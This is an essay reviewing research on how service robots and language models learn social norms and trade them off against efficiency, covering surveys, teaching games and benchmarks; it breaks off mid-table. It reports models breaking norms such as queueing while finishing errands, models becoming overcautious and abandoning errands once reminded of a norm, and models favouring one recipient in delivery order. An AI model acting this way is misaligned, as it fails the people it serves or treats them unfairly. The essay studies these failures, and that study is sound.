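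*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) treats conflicts like this as a normal part of life. Such conflicts are a serious problem for standard logics of obligation, in which two duties that can't both be fulfilled imply that everything is a duty. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let a robot temporarily suspend a norm, with a penalty for doing so. The robot ranks norms by priority and uses weights to choose between norms of equal rank. It aims to suspend the least important norms for the shortest time and obey all the others.

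Their example is a simulated vacuum cleaning robot with four norms, whose weights the researchers chose:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all the rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

Suppose someone talking to a colleague is about to walk into a room with a dangerous mess on the floor. The robot can prevent the injury only by interrupting. It incurs a penalty of 5 for each step in which it suspends the norm against interrupting and 40,000 for each step in which it suspends the norm against injury, so it interrupts.

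This adds penalties together again, so many small breaches could outweigh a serious one. If penalties simply added up over time, 8,000 steps of interrupting would be as bad as one step of allowing an injury. (In practice, the model gives later penalties less weight, which can prevent this.) A strict ranking would avoid the problem, because no amount of interrupting could outweigh an injury. But strict rankings can be too rigid for everyday manners. If order of arrival ranked strictly above speed, B and C would have to wait behind A even if A's job took all afternoon.

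So the two sides are closer than they appear. Scheutz helped to develop both methods, and the earlier one relies on weights whenever norms of equal priority conflict. Cleaning the rooms is one of the vacuum robot's norms, so the robot uses the weights to choose between cleaning and courtesy. Representing norms separately still has advantages, since the robot can name the norm it suspended and apologise for it. But the robot also needs to know how much speed to give up for a given courtesy. Scheutz and Little mention later work on inferring such weights from observed behaviour, so people could help to set them.

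### Limits for some norms and weights for others

Some evidence suggests that people want to combine limits and weights. Gates and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, in which people who did not know their place in a society preferred the highest average income, provided nobody fell below a minimum. The minimum is a limit, and above it people accepted that some would earn more than others.

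Chang and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2020 experiment by Claure and others in which a program divided playing time between stronger and weaker players. When weaker players got at most 25% of the time, they considered this unfair, although the stronger players thought it was fair. When they got up to 33%, both groups considered it fair. A robot could treat a figure like this as a guaranteed minimum and divide the remaining time for efficiency. Chang and colleagues cite the result to support a formula with no minimum, so a large enough gain in efficiency could still leave one teammate with none of the work they like.

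At the counter, the robot could combine a six-minute penalty each time someone overtakes a customer with a rule that no more than two people may overtake the same customer. If A's job took ten minutes, B and C would still go first. A fourth customer with a one-minute job would have to wait behind A, even though going first would save another nine minutes overall. The limit would also prevent a steady stream of quick jobs from keeping A waiting forever.

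A survey that varied only the length of A's job could help show which norms people consider limits. If people treat order of arrival as a weight, the share who want the robot to serve A first should eventually fall close to zero as the job gets longer. If the share levels off at 30%, those people may consider it a limit, or they may be answering carelessly. A question with an obvious answer would help identify careless respondents. In the case of the customers with strong accents, the share of respondents who want the robot to serve people in turn should hardly fall, however much time serving people out of turn would save.

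## Can teaching on the job or a language model replace the survey?

Whoever writes a survey has to guess, before the robot arrives, which situations will matter there. New employees learn the manners of a workplace without a survey. They arrive knowing the basics, and colleagues tell them the rest and correct their mistakes. A robot could learn in a similar way if people taught it while it worked. A language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text, might supply the basics.

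### A game for correcting the robot

Malle and colleagues at Brown University combine a survey with teaching. Researchers first list the norms in the place where the robot will work. They can ask the people there, and for a robot nursing assistant they would also read training materials and hospital manuals and interview staff. This starting norm base records, for each context, which actions a norm governs and how strongly. The robot treats all other actions as irrelevant in that context, which keeps the list short.

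The list then goes into a program that plans actions but does not yet have a robot body. People from the community test the program in a norm-learning game. A player might tell it that it is at the front desk and that the supervising nurse wants it to deliver Ms. Jones's medication to her room. The program proposes a series of actions, and the player corrects them. Later versions of the game use virtual reality, where players watch a simulated robot carry out its plan. A physical robot starts work only after these tests show that it follows the norms reliably and that people trust it.

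The corrections make the list more specific. A robot that keeps quiet in a patient's room may learn that it should still answer the patient's questions and announce itself when it brings medication. A survey would cover these cases only if its writer had thought of them.

Players can also change a norm's strength, so they could set the balance between speed and manners. Suppose efficiency has its example strength of 0.3 and waiting one's turn has an invented strength of 0.2. The program proposes to board the elevator ahead of someone, and a player objects that it's more important to let them go first. The objection shows that waiting one's turn belongs above 0.3, but not whether it belongs at 0.31 or 0.9. To find the trade-off rate, the game would have to vary the delay from round to round, as a survey would. Malle and colleagues don't describe such rounds, though the game could easily include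 them.

They point out that giving one action priority often just means doing it first. A robot that announces itself before entering the patient's room follows both norms and loses a second or two, but changing the order of actions doesn't resolve the conflict in the elevator.

The game is especially useful for learning prohibitions. People who behave well rarely show a robot what it mustn't do, and participants in the Brown surveys listed fewer prohibitions than prescriptions. In a game, the program can propose something rude and be corrected without upsetting anyone. It can also compare corrections from all its players, point out inconsistencies and ask for clarification.

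The game is still close to a survey, since players judge proposals for imagined situations and a bad proposal has no real consequences. The main difference is that the robot's latest mistake determines the next question.

### Telling and scoring

People can teach a robot by naming the right action (instruction) or by rating what it did (evaluation). According to *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), people who taught norms to a simulated robot used both methods, choosing between them based on how expert the robot seemed and how well it was learning.

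Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, present a program that learns from both. It moves around a grid of 50 squares, where it has to reach a goal and avoid colours that stand for prohibited rooms. It keeps a weight for each of five colours, uses the weights to estimate how good each move is, and chooses better moves more often. After each lesson, it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

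L = −f log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the program takes action a, and f is the teacher's score for that action. A positive score makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. An instruction works like a score of one for the action that the teacher named.

The formula implies that instruction and criticism work best at different times. In a simplified case, a robot can only yield or push in, and it currently yields 10% of the time. The strength of a lesson is how fast it raises the advantage of yielding. If the teacher tells the robot to yield, the strength is 1 − 0.1, or 0.9. If the teacher instead gives the robot a score of −2 for pushing in, the strength is only 2 × 0.1, or 0.2. Once the robot yields half the time, instruction has a strength of 0.5 and criticism a strength of 1. Criticism alone would therefore change a robot's firm habit slowly.

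Hsiung and colleagues tested the program with simulated teachers. When a teacher mixed instruction with evaluation, meaning scores for the latest move, the program usually reached its goal and rarely broke a norm. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation seemed to be the best compromise, though the proportions made only a modest difference. The program tended to break fewer norms with more instruction and to reach its goal more often with more evaluation. These teachers all wanted the same behaviour, so it is a little worrying that a robot's balance between manners and efficiency could depend partly on how people happen to teach it.

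The program had more trouble with a teacher who compared each move with the robot's current behaviour and considered its long-term consequences. Versions that planned far ahead reached the goal but often broke norms, while short-sighted versions broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal. Earlier experiments cited by Hsiung and colleagues found that people's feedback can depend on the robot's current behaviour. For example, people may praise a robot for hesitating if it usually pushes in, but give no credit to one that always waits. If the robot takes each score as a judgement of the action alone, it will misjudge how much people mind.

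Real teachers may also do better than the simulated ones, which chose between instruction and evaluation at random. In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, the robot learned faster and performed better when teachers could give more general feedback, telling it which rooms were acceptable instead of how to move through each one.

### A robot that asks

A robot can also ask what people allow before it does anything. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, took a Pepper robot to ten places at Penn State University, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each one, the robot filmed its surroundings, guessed what kind of place it was in, and asked the experimenter to confirm. It guessed right at eight of the ten. It then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to talk loudly, talk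 quietly, be quiet, listen, watch or walk around. Ayub and Wagner set the limit to avoid annoying people, and the three questions took about ten seconds.

Pepper records its certainty that people permit an action as a range between 0 and 1. A "yes" gives a range from 1 to 1, and a "no" gives 0 to 0. Pepper was told that it wasn't allowed to talk quietly in the first library and that it was in the second, so the range became 0 to 0.5.

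The final table has 24 entries, six of which combine two conflicting answers. That accounts for all 30 questions Pepper could have asked. So whenever Pepper asked the same question about two places of the same kind, it got opposite answers. Every entry that looks certain rests on a single answer. The table implies that Pepper wasn't allowed to be quiet in one of the libraries. The experimenter based the answers on earlier studies of norms, so they don't show what the people in those rooms wanted.

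Pepper also learned that it may not use its camera in bathrooms, but only after it had filmed one to work out where it was. A robot that asks permission has to act before it gets an answer, and that action may already break the rule.

The ranges come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that lets a robot leave part of its belief undecided and give more weight to more reliable statements. Suppose a receptionist tells the robot that it must let people board first, and a courier in a hurry says it needn't. The robot considers the receptionist's statement 80% reliable and the courier's 40%. Because the statements contradict each other, they can't both be reliable, so the robot discards that case, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. In the remaining 0.68, only the receptionist is reliable with a probability of 0.48, only the courier with 0.08, and neither with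 0.12. Dividing by 0.68 gives about 71% support for the duty and 12% against it, with 18% undecided. The robot's range is therefore 0.71 to 0.88.

The result is the same whichever person speaks first. But in Pepper's table, a "no" followed by a "yes" leaves a range of 0 to 0.5, while a "yes" followed by a "no" evidently leaves 0.5 to 1.

It is less clear where the robot would get its reliability figures. The receptionist may only be repeating company policy because a manager is listening. The robot must also notice when people repeat themselves. If it had heard only the receptionist and counted the same statement twice, its support for the duty would rise from 80% to 96%. Even a well-founded figure measures how sure the robot is that a norm exists, not how much the norm matters. A robot could be almost certain that people expect it to say "good morning" but still be unwilling to delay a delivery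 by ten seconds to do so.

### Who corrects a working robot?

Teaching on the job lets people judge what happens, including things no researcher thought to describe. But to find out how much delay people will accept, a robot sometimes has to delay them too long. With a survey, researchers can ask about a robot pushing in without making anyone in the lobby miss a ride.

The people who correct the robot are also an unrepresentative sample. Someone it pushes past knows what happened and can complain on the spot, while the customer upstairs only knows that lunch is late and may not realize that the robot's manners caused the delay. If the robot adjusts its trade-off rate after every complaint in the lobby, the rate could keep rising past the six minutes that the office as a whole would choose. The company could also ask customers about the delay, but that would mean running a survey again.

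People also adapt to the robot. They may stop correcting it because it has improved or because they have given up, and the robot can't tell which. It could treat silence as missing information instead of approval, but it would then need another way to find out what people think.

### What language models do without a reminder

A language model can describe good manners without any lessons from the people in a building, but it is less certain to act on them. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, on everyday errands in 550 simulated scenes. The models can interpret images, so they could see each scene from the robot's point of view. In one type of scene, the errand was to collect a toy bear from a pickup point where people were waiting in line, but the instructions didn't mention the line. The models chose from a fixed set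 of actions, and the researchers checked whether they completed the errand and whether they followed the norm.

Without a reminder, the models completed the errand in 67.4% of trials but kept the norm in only 24.7%. In nearly half of all trials, they completed the errand and broke the norm. A general reminder, such as to follow traffic rules, helped, and stating the exact rule usually helped more. The table shows how often the three models together kept the norm, in percent:

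| Norm | No reminder | General reminder | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the queue | 9.3 | 35.3 | 32.0 |
| Speak to someone who is in the way | 38.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 |
| Don't interrupt a conversation | 68.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 |
| Stay out of private rooms | 0.7 | 16.7 | 71.3 |
| Return shared objects | 0.0 | 10.7 | 50.0 |
| Wash used dishes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| All eleven norms | 24.7 | 43.9 | 63.8 |

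The scores partly reflect how the researchers set the tasks. Washing a dish and returning a mop both come after the errand, so a model that stops when the errand is done will always fail. When somebody was blocking a toy, the model could pass both tests just by speaking to them, without taking the toy. The queue result is harder to explain by task design, because even with instructions not to cut in line, the models failed to join the end of it about two times in three.

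Reminding a model of the norm could also make it too cautious. In the scenes about interrupting, the errand was to ask someone for directions. When the researchers stated the norm, the models interrupted people less often, but in half the trials they in effect gave up the errand, asking no one for directions although someone else nearby was free to talk. The share of trials in which they completed the errand and kept the norm fell from 56.0% to 42.7%.

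Zhao and colleagues then tried other kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro. On its own, the model followed the norm in 21.6% of scenes. Adding five rules from a collection of more than 150,000 social norms raised this only to 24.5%, but adding a written description of what mattered in the scene, such as that several people were standing in an ordered line, raised it to 67.1%. This suggests that the model has learned the norms but fails to recognize when they apply. However, not all the descriptions were neutral, since the one for private rooms included an instruction to consider whether to enter.

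A survey could not fix this problem either, because a robot can't use a trade-off rate if it doesn't notice when the rate applies. A second, smaller model could help by pointing out the relevant norm. The researchers trained one to write a cue from the image and the errand, and with these cues Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm in 50.2% of scenes.

*NormAct* doesn't directly test the balance between speed and manners. Every scene has a solution that completes the errand and follows the norm, and the time taken doesn't affect the score. A model that always waited in line would get full marks even if its package were urgent and the line took an hour.

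### Learning a norm by watching

Some norms are local, so a model can't have read about them. In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer joins a simulated community, for example in a café, whose members follow a rule that nobody explains. The rules are deliberately arbitrary. People might have to leave by a particular door, for instance, or queue in a zigzag. When somebody breaks the rule, a red X marks them for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule from its own mistakes and the others' behaviour. After that it gets no more feedback and has to complete new tasks without breaking the rule.

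Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3% of episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. Smaller models almost always failed. In a different layout with the same rule, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 51.3% of episodes. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so it mostly had trouble discovering the rule, not following it. Human participants reached 88.0%, but this figure counts only the best performance on each of 25 rules. Since 50 people tried two rules each, each rule had about four attempts on average, and a typical person may have done considerably worse.

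The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from seeing others break the rule, and hardly anything from watching others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol's working rule was that agents had to keep more than six squares away from members of other groups. It then watched others make 173 moves that contradicted this rule without any penalty, but revised it only after incurring a penalty itself. Most human participants reported relying either on what others did or about equally on that and their own mistakes.

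If a service robot needs to break a norm to discover it, somebody has to put up with each violation. In an office, the evidence would also be less clear than a red X, since people may sigh, say nothing or complain the next day. But real norms are seldom as arbitrary as a zigzag queue, so a model's general knowledge should help it more in an office than in *NormGym*.

Training has not yet solved the problem. Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose permissible actions and to judge the actions of others. This raised its success rate on unfamiliar rules from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

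Both benchmarks suggest that people should state their norms to a model rather than expect it to infer them. Surveys and teaching are still useful, though a model may need less information from them than a robot that starts with no prior knowledge.

### Who gets the first delivery?

A language model can also introduce preferences that nobody in the building chose. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, asked three models which of two people a robot should deliver to first. The two people lived equally far away, and the robot had to return to its depot between deliveries. The only stated difference between them was their complaint rate, which was low for one and high for the other.

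GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini consistently favoured one recipient and o1 the other, but the paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about which. Either preference is questionable, because serving frequent complainers first rewards complaining, while serving them last punishes people who may have had good reason to complain. The instructions invited the models to consider information about the recipients, so favouring one didn't violate an order to be impartial. The instructions also allowed a model to choose at random if it rated the two claims as equal.

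In the main experiment, a robot had to take a confidential document about an employee's leave to one of two equally distant staff members. The models consistently chose Mary, who was 55 and American, over Tom, who was 25 and Asian, so she would get all the work. Mary and Tom differed in gender, age and background, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may choose differently.

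Liu and colleagues propose to blur sensitive information before the model receives it. They measure unfairness as the logarithm of the ratio between two people's expected burdens. In a simplified version, the system swaps Tom's and Mary's details in 27% of requests. A model that always picks the person described as Mary would then give her 73% of the tasks, 2.7 times as many as Tom, so the measure would be about one. If the system swapped the details in half of requests, the two would share the work equally and the measure would be zero.

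Blurring data works only if the robot doesn't need the information. A robot shouldn't receive blurred data about who uses a wheelchair, because it may have to leave wheelchair users more room. Complaint rates are simpler, since a company that doesn't want them to affect the order of deliveries can leave them out.

### A draft for people to correct

The most promising use of a language model may be to draft the starting norm base. It could list the likely norms for an elevator lobby or a hospital ward in seconds, and the people there could delete, add and rerank them in the norm-learning game. Checking a list also seems easier than writing one, judging by the Brown surveys. The robot would then receive the norms as explicit statements, which the models in both benchmarks handled better than hints from the surroundings.

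People would not catch every mistake, though. They can spot a wrong norm on the list more easily than a missing one. A biased delivery order might not show up in the list, because it appears only when the model chooses between particular people. The recipients can't easily correct it either. Someone who always gets the second delivery sees only their own package arrive, so they don't know that the robot went elsewhere first. To find the bias, the company would have to compare its delivery records across recipients.

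The model's draft would also need trade-off rates, such as how many minutes late an urgent parcel may be before the robot should push in. A model would probably give a plausible number if asked, but neither benchmark tests whether such numbers match those of any real group of people. Employees might also accept six minutes because the draft proposed it, when they would have chosen three without it.

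None of these studies tests a model's draft together with a community's corrections. The simulated communities in *NormGym* follow a script, the reminders in *NormAct* come from researchers, and the teachers in the test by Hsiung and colleagues are programs. Researchers could test the combination directly by randomly dividing the employees of one building into three groups. The first would correct a model's draft, the second a draft with deliberate errors, such as a rate of twenty minutes instead of six, and the third would answer a survey without seeing a draft. If the first two groups arrived at similar norms and rates, and these matched the survey's, the draft would have saved work without biasing the result.

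## How far can people's answers be trusted?

A survey of an office's employees is a good benchmark for a robot's manners only if they would give roughly the same answers when asked in different words, from another position in the lobby, or a week later. The available evidence suggests their answers depend partly on how and when researchers ask. Some of these effects would change the trade-off rate the robot learns, while others would only make it less certain.

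### Remembering norms and recognising them

The Brown University surveys asked about norms in two ways and got very different results. When Malle and colleagues had people list norms from memory, they listed an average of 3.7 to 7.4, depending on the scene. On average, even the most popular norm for a scene occurred to no more than 77% of them, and the tenth most popular to fewer than a quarter. Yet over 90% of those who judged ready-made lists accepted the prescriptions that belonged to the scene.

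Free listing underestimates how much people agree, because someone who doesn't think of "wait your turn" within a minute may still be furious when a robot pushes in.

Recognition has the opposite weakness. Half of the 14 norms that participants saw for each scene came from other scenes, and people accepted about half of those prescriptions too. Some may have applied in both scenes, but people may also say "yes" to anything that sounds reasonable.

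For prohibitions, ready-made lists are even less informative. People accepted between 70 and 82% of the prohibitions they were shown, with only a small difference between those that belonged to the scene and those that didn't. They also took longer to decide. One reason may be that prohibitions are less specific to a place. Of the 80 prohibitions people had listed most often, only 37 appeared for a single scene, whereas most prescriptions did. If a company asked its employees which of fifty actions a robot must not perform in the lobby, they might well prohibit most of them.

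Researchers can reduce both errors by combining the methods. They could collect norms through free listing, add norms from unrelated places, and ask a second group which ones apply. If 93% accepted "board in order of arrival" and 50% accepted the norms from elsewhere, the gap of 43 percentage points would be more informative than the 93% alone. Researchers should also ask what robots should do, since the Brown surveys asked what people should do.

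### Describing an act and judging it

Asking people for facts may seem safer than asking them for judgements. Respondents could watch videos and say only whether the robot boarded before someone who had arrived earlier. A programmer could then count every such case as pushing in.

*Judging Facts, Judging Norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that asking people to describe something gives different results from asking them whether it breaks a rule. One group of participants said whether an image or a text had certain features, such as whether a dog looked aggressive. Another group saw a rule about those features and said whether the image or text broke it. Applying the rule to the first group's descriptions produced more violations than the second group reported.

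People who judge whether a robot was rude can allow for circumstances that a description of its actions leaves out. If the person at the elevator is on the phone and waves the robot ahead, a respondent may truthfully report that the robot boarded out of turn, but wouldn't call it rude. A robot that learned from descriptions would follow the rule too strictly and waste time. The remedy is to ask people whether the act is acceptable in that situation, since that is what the robot will have to decide.

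### Who respondents imagine they are

Kim and colleagues' participants judged a delivery robot differently as bystanders and as customers. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) also found differences between roles for a self-driving golf cart in a shopping mall or an airport terminal. They surveyed 116 people in the United States and Canada online, randomly assigning 57 to imagine being a pedestrian near the cart and 59 to imagine being a passenger on it.

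In one scene, the cart is stuck behind a pedestrian who has other people on one side and a row of pylons on the other. People in the role of the pedestrian and those in the role of the passenger were each prepared to put up with the inconvenience themselves. Most of the pedestrians said they would get out of the cart's way, usually by moving to the right, while the passengers clearly preferred the cart to stay behind the pedestrian until it had room to overtake.

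Pedestrians mostly gave fear as their reason. They felt uneasy with a cart behind them or worried that it would hit them, and they mentioned the cart's right of way only twice. Passengers most often said that staying behind was the safest option, and 11 times they mentioned the principle that the cart shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way. A company that surveyed only pedestrians might conclude that its cart can expect people to move. The two groups also answered slightly different questions, because pedestrians said what they would do and passengers said what they expected to happen. Even so, asking people for their reasons can show whether they think a robot deserves to go first or just want to get away from it.

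The roles also mattered when the cart came up behind a group of pedestrians. Participants felt less safe when it asked to pass than when it followed them. Passengers considered asking more dangerous and less appropriate than following, whereas pedestrians showed no significant difference on either point. This makes the Open Roboethics result, in which asking was the favourite option for urgent mail, look less general, because being asked a question at an elevator door is different from hearing a request from a vehicle behind you.

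### What the question leaves out

Golchoubian and colleagues used sketches of each scene from above because the pandemic prevented them from testing a real cart. They acknowledge that the sketches could convey little about the cart's speed, size and lights, or about how an encounter unfolds. They also doubt whether everyone imagined the setting and their own role in it.

Participants seem to have filled in missing details with what they knew about roads. When asked where the cart should drive in a corridor, people who chose the left cited the traffic rule that faster vehicles keep left or overtake on the left 37 times, far more than any other reason. They might not think of that rule in a real mall, beside a cart moving at walking pace.

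Missing details can also make people appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose everyone in an office has the same trade-off rate of three minutes, with the weights from the earlier invented example. If respondents read only that the parcel "would be late", half may imagine a one-minute delay and half a five-minute one. About 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would want the robot to yield. Overall, the answers would split evenly, which a researcher could easily mistake for a deep division over manners.

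The obvious remedy is to state the length of the delay, the number of elevators and the parcel's contents. But a question can't mention everything, so it also helps to ask respondents afterwards what they assumed.

### A waiter who answers back

Surveys of robot manners often leave out how the person has treated the robot. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios*, Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this on 24 students at a Swedish university. Each student sat at a table with a researcher playing another customer, while a Pepper robot controlled by a hidden operator served them both.

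Each student experienced four versions of the scene, in which the robot and the other customer were either polite or rude. The rude customer complained that the coffee looked like brown water. The rude robot told customers to hurry up and asked one who wanted faster service whether they were blind. After each version, the students rated the robot's behaviour and their own comfort on a scale from one to five:

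| Robot | Other customer | Robot polite | Robot fair | Robot's behaviour justifiable | Student comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | Polite | 4.96 | 4.63 | 4.63 | 4.21 |
| Polite | Rude | 4.79 | 3.83 | 4.12 | 3.17 |
| Rude | Polite | 1.42 | 1.83 | 1.87 | 2.88 |
| Rude | Rude | 1.71 | 3.12 | 3.21 | 2.38 |

When the customer was rude too, the students rated the rude robot about 1.3 points higher for fairness, but only 0.3 points higher for politeness. They evidently thought the robot was about as rude, but that the customer deserved it more. A survey that asked only whether the robot behaved "appropriately" would not separate fairness from politeness.

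The choice of question could even reverse what the robot learns. If a customer has insulted it, the fairness ratings suggest that answering back is a fairly minor offence, but the comfort ratings suggest that it is the worst thing the robot could do. The students felt least comfortable when both sides were rude, because as bystanders they had to listen to the quarrel whoever started it. In every comparison, though, the polite robot did better than the rude one in the same situation, so the evidence hardly supports a robot that insults people back.

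The students also gave different answers about a particular robot and about robots in general. In their written comments on the robot that had been rude to a rude customer, they most often said its behavior wasn't nice but was understandable. When asked about robots in general being rude to rude people, 17 of the 24 were completely or partly negative, mainly because robots have no feelings to hurt. Kaptelinin and colleagues suggest that people treat a robot in front of them more like someone acting for their own reasons.

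That may be right, but the two questions weren't closely matched. One was about how much the students liked a robot, and the other was about whether a kind of behaviour was acceptable. The particular robot still scored only 2.3 out of five for likeability. The students also weren't typical café customers, because they were taking a master's course in human–robot interaction and had programmed a Pepper before. Even so, a company would be wise to ask about the specific situations its robot will encounter, including what the customer did first.

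### Do people want human manners from a robot?

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by studying how people treat each other and giving the robot the same manners. But people may not want everything from a robot that they want from a colleague.

In *Should robots be polite?*, Lumer and Buschmeier (2023) interviewed 17 German speakers, most of them students. They first asked about politeness in general, which everyone took to mean politeness between people. They then revealed a Furhat, a talking robot head, and asked what participants expected from it. Two kinds of politeness emerged from the answers. Rule-governed politeness means following learned conventions, such as saying "thank you" or using the formal German word for "you". Adaptive politeness means responding to the individual, for instance by listening attentively, considering their mood or telling a white lie.

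Participants expected both kinds of politeness from each other. They mostly expected only the first from a robot, and at a constant level, since a robot doesn't get hungry or have a bad day. The main exception was at home, where nine people expected to be able to adjust a robot's manners to their taste. Lumer and Buschmeier conclude that culturally suitable conventions are a good basis for robots in public places and adaptive politeness may be necessary only in private.

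This conclusion depends on what "expect" means, because participants may have been predicting what a robot would do rather than saying what it should do. Many of their reasons were predictions, for example that robots lack feelings or that the technology isn't flexible enough. Someone can predict that a robot will ignore their bad mood and still wish it wouldn't. Such predictions also go out of date. The interviews took place in June and July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT made adaptable conversation with a machine familiar to the public.

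A short encounter may be enough to change some people's expectations. Fifteen participants talked to the robot after the interview. Five said their views had changed, six said they hadn't, and four gave no clear answer. Those whose views stayed the same seemed to be more interested in technology on average. This is only weak evidence, because the conversation was in English although the interviews were in German. The interviews were also about how a robot talks, so we may learn little from them about whether it should give up its place at an elevator.

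A survey can separate the two meanings by asking respondents both what they think the robot will do and what they think it should do. The second answer is the relevant one for learning a norm.

### The same question on another day

Even when a question is clear, people may answer it differently the next time. To find out how often this happens, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues repeatedly asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024). Their two studies had 30 and 82 participants, who answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

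The researchers measured stability as the share of times a person chose the patient they chose more often. Scores could range from 50%, for someone who chose each patient equally often, to 100%, for someone who always chose the same one. Average stability was between 82 and 90% for questions on which people disagreed with one another. In the second study, it was at least 99% for questions on which almost everyone agreed.

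A score of 86% is less impressive than it sounds. If a person gives their usual answer to a difficult case with a probability of 0.86 each time, a company that surveyed them twice would get contradictory answers about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Few of these reversals can have been accidental, because in the second study a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases. People were less consistent on questions they found harder or took longer to answer.

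A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern in 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer in 6 to 20% of cases, depending on the question. They were most consistent when nearly all the differences between the patients favoured the same patient. The rate of inconsistency in the population may be higher, because 1,410 people started the study, and those who kept coming back and passed the attention checks were probably more careful than the rest.

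Older research on moral dilemmas gives mixed evidence on whether people's answers stay the same. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* describes an experiment by Helzer and others in which people judged five situations where someone has to sacrifice one valuable thing to save another. At least eight days later, some of them judged the same situations again. The correlation between their average judgements in the two sessions was 0.66, where 1 would mean a perfect match, and Helzer and others considered this highly consistent. But averages can hide changes, since a person who approved of only the first two sacrifices in one session and only the last two in the next would have the same average both times.

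None of these experiments concerned robots. People have far more practice with queues than with allocating kidneys, so their answers about sharing an elevator with a robot could be more consistent, but they may also take the question less seriously.

### Noise or a change of mind?

Inconsistent answers are less of a problem for the robot if they are random. People change their answers most often when the two options are about equally good, as at a three-minute delay in the invented office, and then neither choice would be a bad mistake. Random changes also partly cancel out across a group. If 60 of 100 employees said one day that the robot should yield, and a random tenth of each side switched the next day, 58 would then say it should yield.

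Averaging more old answers doesn't help when people have really changed their minds. If employees come to think that a robot should accept a five-minute delay rather than push in, one that still accepts only three minutes will be ruder than they want.

It is hard to tell the two apart from one question. Suppose two employees answer the same question about a three-minute delay in five sessions:

| Session | First employee | Second employee |
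|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yield | Push in |
| 2 | Push in | Push in |
| 3 | Yield | Yield |
| 4 | Yield | Yield |
| 5 | Push in | Yield |

Both people have a stability of 60%. The first seems undecided, while the second seems to have changed their mind after the second session. But three answers of one kind and two of the other can occur in ten orders, and in two of these, all the matching answers are next to each other. So even among people who answered at random and happened to split three to two, one in five would show the second person's kind of pattern.

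Keswani and colleagues therefore used all of a person's answers. They fitted a separate logistic model to each session's 60 choices, then compared what the models predicted for 10,000 new pairs of patients. Their measure of agreement is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models made the same prediction for 80% of pairs, and chance would produce 50%, the score would be 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. On average, the models agreed less when more time had passed between sessions. If people were equally careless in every session, the models should disagree about as much after one day as after ten. The decline therefore suggests that some participants changed how they decided.

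But not every real change is an improvement. Some participants came to base their decisions on fewer of the patients' eight features. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired of reading. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to adopt the first kind of change and ignore the second. They also point out that people's choices alone don't show why those choices changed.

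A program trained on people's choices also made more errors for those whose answers and models were both unstable. Its error rate was 5 to 16% higher than for stable people, and its errors became more frequent over time.

A company could repeat a few questions after a week or two, in a different order. If someone's answers conflict, it could show them both answers and ask which one they stand by and why. "I hadn't thought about the person upstairs" is a reason to use the later answer, while "I wasn't really reading" is a reason to use neither. This takes more of employees' time, but the company needs to do it only when the answer would change what the robot does.

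### On a screen and in the lobby

People who answer a survey about an elevator don't miss a ride because of what they choose. The elevator experiments can't show how much this affects their answers. Babel and colleagues used videos and Kim and colleagues used a real robot, but their scenes differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect.

Research on talking machines suggests that people may underestimate the importance of manners when they discuss them in the abstract. Lumer and Buschmeier contrast two groups of earlier studies. In interviews without a robot present, people said they saw conversation with machines as a way to get things done and had little interest in a relationship. But in experiments where people dealt with machines, they were often polite to them and responded well to polite ones. In the elevator case, people could also overestimate the importance of manners, since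 giving way in a survey doesn't make anyone wait.

As a practical compromise, the company could use videos for most questions and stage a few of the same scenes in the lobby. If people were evenly split on whether the robot should wait three minutes in the videos, but only two minutes in the lobby, the company would know that the video answers overstated how long people want the robot to wait.

Videos can also change the opinions that they are supposed to measure. Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?*, showed 210 people in the United States simulated scenes from a city in 2050, where pedestrians and delivery robots share the streets. In each scene, someone warned others of an approaching car, told them that a road was closed or picked up misplaced trash. One group watched robots help people, another watched people help robots, and a third watched people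 help people. Participants then rated how obliged they would feel to help in similar situations, on a scale from −10 (prohibited) to 10 (required):

| What participants had watched | Obligation to help a robot | Obligation to help a person |
|---|---|---|
| Robots helping people | 4.31 | 4.51 |
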